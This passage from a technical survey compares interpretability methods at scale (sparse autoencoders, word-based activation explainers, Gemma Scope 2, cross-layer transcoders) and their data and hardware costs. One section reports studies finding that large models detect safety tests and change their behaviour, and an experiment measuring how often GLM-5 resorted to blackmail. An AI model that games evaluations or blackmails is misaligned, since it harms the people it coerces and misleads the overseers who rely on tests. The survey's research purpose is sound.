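Because of a programming mistake, the larger SAE's eight workers all read the same documents, so it trained on about 125 million distinct tokens eight times each instead of a billion once. When the team retrained it on a billion distinct tokens, explained variance rose only from 0.711 to 0.713. This supports Koriagin and colleagues' finding that an SAE can be trained repeatedly on a small sample, and extends it to a dictionary 16 times larger than their largest. Like their main measure, this comparison doesn't show whether the SAE missed rare features.

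Goodfire's run on Kimi K2 Thinking shows that recording one layer's activations for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is practical on a trillion-parameter model. A large university group could rent the hardware to do this.

### Explaining activations in words

Some newer methods train a language model to describe another model's activations in words. They need much less recorded data than an SAE, but much more computation for each activation.

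De Schamphelaere and colleagues call their method a maximally-activating example metamodel, or MAEM. It takes a direction in the residual stream and writes a text that activates it:

1. The researchers make a copy of the model they are studying. This copy becomes the writer.
2. They insert the direction into the writer's residual stream at a placeholder token, and the writer produces a text.
3. The original model reads the text without any insertion.
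4. The writer's reward is the highest cosine similarity between the direction and the original model's activations on the text. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way.

The team first trained the writer on 8 million examples, then used the reward to improve it. Half the examples paired activations with the text that produced them, and the other half paired SAE directions with texts that activate them. The reward stage had a pool of about 470,000 activations and the same number of SAE directions. All the activations together take up only 46 GB at 16 bits, but the reward stage generated 4.9 million texts, and the original model had to process each one.

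Training the writer also takes a lot of memory. At 32 bits, the weights, gradients and two running averages take 16 bytes per parameter. For a 27B model, that comes to 432 GB, or 54 GB on each of the team's eight GPUs. Training all the weights of a writer copied from Kimi K2 Thinking would take about 16.6 TB, more than the memory of 200 H100s.

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) uses one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The NLA for the same Qwen model used activations from 10 positions in each of 100,000 documents, about 10 GB in total. Training the describing model updated only small added matrices, which saves memory, but the rebuilding model started as a full fine-tune of Qwen's layers up to 42.

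The table compares these methods with the Jacobian lens and with a search through 10 million tokens of text. In the first test, a judge chose which of ten concepts a direction represented. In the other two tests, each method had to identify a topic or an intermediate fact that the prompt implied but never stated.

| Method | Concept identified | Unstated topic named | Unstated fact named |
|---|---|---|---|
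| MAEM | 95.8% | 28.4% | 50.0% |
| NLA | 92.8% | 48.0% | 81.5% |
| Jacobian lens, one layer | 85.3% | 10.8% | 20.7% |
| Text search | 61.4% | 8.8% | 31.5% |

The NLA did best at naming unstated content, but its descriptions were about four times as long as the MAEM's texts. Reading eight layers instead of one raised the Jacobian lens's scores to 15.7% and 41.3%, so some of its disadvantage comes from recording only one layer.

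Anyone can check a text from the MAEM by running the original model. An NLA's description has no such direct test, and the describer may add information of its own that the activation doesn't contain.

Neither method removes the need for large recordings. When another model wrote descriptions of SAE features from the MAEM's texts, the descriptions matched 38% of the passages that activated each feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on real passages. The MAEM's texts were too similar to one another to show the full range of a feature. The MAEM also learned from two million SAE features, so training it requires a trained SAE, while training the NLA doesn't.

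### Every layer at once: Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. It covers five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. The company reports that it stored about 110 PB of data and trained over a trillion parameters.

For each layer, McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention heads' outputs, the MLP output and the residual stream. They also trained a transcoder, which additionally needs the MLP's input. The widths of all the layers in the five models add up to about 646,000, so recording these four sites at 32 bits takes about 10.3 MB for every token that all five models process. If the team recorded the same number of tokens from each model, 110 PB corresponds to nearly 11 billion tokens per model, and the 27B model would account for about half the data.

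The 27B model has 62 layers with a width of 5,376. At each of three sites per layer, Google DeepMind trained SAEs with about 16,000 and 262,000 features, each at two sparsity levels. These SAEs alone have about a trillion weights, so Google DeepMind's figure of a trillion parameters is probably a conservative lower bound.

Even this suite includes dictionaries with a million features only for the residual stream at four layers of each model. At those layers, each type of SAE or transcoder was trained with more than one random seed for only one combination of size and sparsity.

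Networks that span layers are harder to train. Their input grows with the number of layers. At 32 bits, a batch of 4,096 tokens takes up 88 MB for one layer of the 27B model and 5.5 GB for all 62. The number of weights grows faster than the input, because a feature that reads one layer can contribute to that layer and every later one. With L layers, the decoder needs weights for L(L + 1)/2 pairs of layers. Without optimisation, computation also grows with the square of the number of layers.

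McDougall and colleagues used sparse kernels to make the computation grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The kernels don't reduce the number of weights, so they also split the decoder among many processors.

The next table estimates the size of a cross-layer transcoder with 16,384 features per layer, an illustrative number that does not come from the release. The training memory estimate assumes 12 bytes per weight, as in OmniLens.

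| Model studied | Layers | Layer pairs | Transcoder weights | Training memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 18 | 171 | 2 billion | 24 GB |
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 351 | 7 billion | 85 GB |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 595 | 26 billion | 317 GB |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 1,176 | 77 billion | 924 GB |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 1,953 | 177 billion | 2.1 TB |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61 | 1,891 | 229 billion | 2.8 TB |

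For each of the five Gemma models, the cross-layer transcoder has more weights than the model it is meant to explain. The release includes cross-layer transcoders only for the 270M and 1B models, probably because they grow so large for bigger models. The open-source library circuit-tracer also offers cross-layer transcoders for a slightly larger model, Gemma 2 2B. One for Kimi K2 Thinking would be only somewhat larger than one for Gemma 3 27B, but its training data, the MLP inputs and outputs from every layer, would take up 5.2 PB for 3 billion tokens.

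For all five models, the team instead trained crosscoders on four layers, about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through the model. A crosscoder is an SAE that works on several layers at once and can find a feature spread across them. Four layers form only 10 pairs, which makes a crosscoder for a 27B model feasible, but the crosscoder can't show what happens in the layers left out.

McDougall and colleagues also started the multi-layer networks from features of the finished single-layer SAEs instead of training them from scratch. Simply joining these SAEs gave several copies of the same concept, because neighbouring layers have similar features. The team therefore worked forward through the layers, and each time it chose a feature, it excluded the most similar feature in each later layer. After training, the features were still fairly close to their starting points.

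The SAEs for the chat versions of Gemma 3 also started from existing ones. The team had the chat models reply to real user prompts from two public collections, then fine-tuned the earlier SAEs on the resulting activations. Reusing SAEs makes training faster and lets researchers compare a feature before and after chat training, but it could make the new SAEs less likely to find features that exist only in the chat model.

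For a few SAEs, the team added a short training stage that rewards keeping the model's predictions unchanged when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. Saved activations can't support this stage, because the model has to run with the replacement in place.

Cross-layer transcoders seem to have an advantage over separate transcoders. Researchers use both to graph the features that lead to a particular prediction. In an example from McDougall and colleagues, which used one prompt on Gemma 3 1B, the cross-layer version needed fewer features to account for the same share of the influence. One prompt is limited evidence for a method that requires far more resources.

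### Can small models stand in for large ones?

Few researchers would need to record from a trillion-parameter model if small models worked the same way as large ones. Small models are good enough for testing software, and some findings from them also hold in larger models. For example, the OmniLens tests on Llama 3 8B reproduced an earlier GPT-2 result that a few attention heads carry much of the visible toxicity. But the best places to intervene differed between the two models.

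Tools can also behave differently on models of different sizes. Pettyjohn and colleagues ranked attention heads by toxicity with both the logit lens and trained lenses. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.73 on GPT-2 but only 0.02 on the 70B model. Someone who checked the logit lens only on GPT-2 would wrongly expect its ranking to be similar to that of the trained lenses on the 70B model.

Some behaviours don't occur in a small model. Pettyjohn and colleagues used questions that refer to an intermediate person or thing without naming it. They took the difference between the activations on these questions and on a prompt that names the intermediate, and added it to the residual stream. On questions built from Wikipedia, this made the correct answer 6.6 times as likely on the 8B model and 5.1 times as likely on the 70B model. For GPT-2, naming the intermediate made the correct answer less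 likely, so there was no helpful difference to add. GPT-2 benefited on a set of hand-written prompts, however, so the result depends on the task as well as the model.

Safety researchers have a similar concern about evaluation awareness, in which a model represents or states that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would make safety evaluations misleading. According to the vLLM-Lens developers, Read et al. (2026) found evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.5 and evaluation gaming, where a model changes its behaviour because of the test, in GLM-5. They say the study didn't find the same phenomenon in smaller models.

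This is a one-sentence summary by people presenting a tool for large models, and it doesn't identify the smaller models or the tests. Failing to find a behaviour in a few small models also doesn't show that size causes it, since the models may differ in training too. Comparing several sizes from one family, such as Gemma 3, would better separate the effects of size and training.

Large models also differ from one another. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes how Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, tested models with fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. Kimi K2.6 scored 60% for evaluation awareness and GLM 5.1 scored 39%. These scores come from the models' responses, not their activations, but they suggest that one large model is an imperfect stand-in for another.

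Access to a large model's activations doesn't guarantee a clear answer either. Smith's AI-generated news summary, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, describes an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute on GLM-5. The team added directions meant to suppress evaluation awareness and measured how often the model resorted to blackmail. Directions from unrelated contrasts, such as where a book is placed, changed the rate just as much. The summary may concern the same research as Read et al. If the result is right, a change in behaviour after such an intervention is not evidence that evaluation awareness caused the original behaviour.

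### Is engineering or the quality of the methods the bottleneck?

Anthropic wrote in a June 2024 post that engineering would be "one of the major bottlenecks" in interpretability. In under a year, its team had moved from studying a small one-layer model to studying Claude 3 Sonnet, and had found tens of millions of features. Early papers had needed relatively little engineering, but at this scale even shuffling the data had become a serious problem. Anthropic was using the post to recruit engineers, so it had a reason to stress their importance.

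In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it would give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, mainly because SAE features had been worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful requests, including on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. The company has since deployed probes with Gemini.

In the Gemma Scope 2 paper, McDougall and colleagues say they are less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures and more interested in practical uses and large-scale circuit analysis. They note that researchers have no agreed measure of an SAE's quality. Their open questions include how much SAEs miss and how they compare with simple baselines on practical tasks. Faster recording would make these questions easier to investigate but wouldn't answer them.

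The argument for more engineering is that SAEs may give weak results because they are too small, were trained on the wrong data or cover only one layer. Testing this requires the infrastructure to train better ones. Google DeepMind later stored 110 PB for Gemma Scope 2, and the paper on that release describes greater engineering challenges than the first release had.

People who prioritize better methods over scale can reply that scale hasn't fixed a known weakness of SAEs. In many tests, SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds still share only a minority of their features. Newer methods can also work well with little data. After training on recordings of tens of gigabytes, the MAEM and the NLA both beat a search through 10 million tokens on the steering-vector test.

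Anthropic's own post partly reconciles the two views. In it, Anthropic calls research and engineering inseparable, and says the team doesn't invest heavily in infrastructure until an idea shows success, because many ideas fail. On that account, engineering becomes the bottleneck only once there is evidence that a method works.

For one-layer SAEs, the evidence now suggests that better methods matter more than better engineering. Software can record activations for 3 billion tokens from a trillion-parameter model in six hours, so another tenfold increase in speed would do little to show whether the features are useful. For cross-layer transcoders, engineering still limits what researchers can test. Outside a few companies, nobody can yet check whether the transcoders' advantage on a 1B model holds on a large one.

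### The scale each type of study has reached

The table gives a large published example of each type described here. Anthropic has also used SAEs and cross-layer transcoders on its own production models, whose sizes it doesn't disclose.

| Type of study | Data | Hardware | Open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 371 texts | 16 H100s, under 5 minutes | Kimi K2.5 (1T) |
| Trained lenses | 98 million tokens at 482 sites, not stored | 96 A100s, about 15 hours | Llama 3.3 70B (405B for eight steps only) |
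| Explanations in words (MAEM) | 4.5 million activations, plus SAE directions | 8 GPUs | Qwen3.6-27B |
| SAE for one layer | 3 billion tokens, 33 TB | 80 GPUs, 6 hours, for recording only | Kimi K2 Thinking (1T) |
| SAEs for every layer | About 110 PB for all of Gemma Scope 2 | Same set-up as the first Gemma Scope | Gemma 3 27B |
| Crosscoders | Activations from four layers | Weights split among many processors | Gemma 3 27B |
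| Cross-layer transcoders | MLP inputs and outputs from every layer | Weights split among many processors | Gemma 3 1B (also Gemma 2 2B, in circuit-tracer) |
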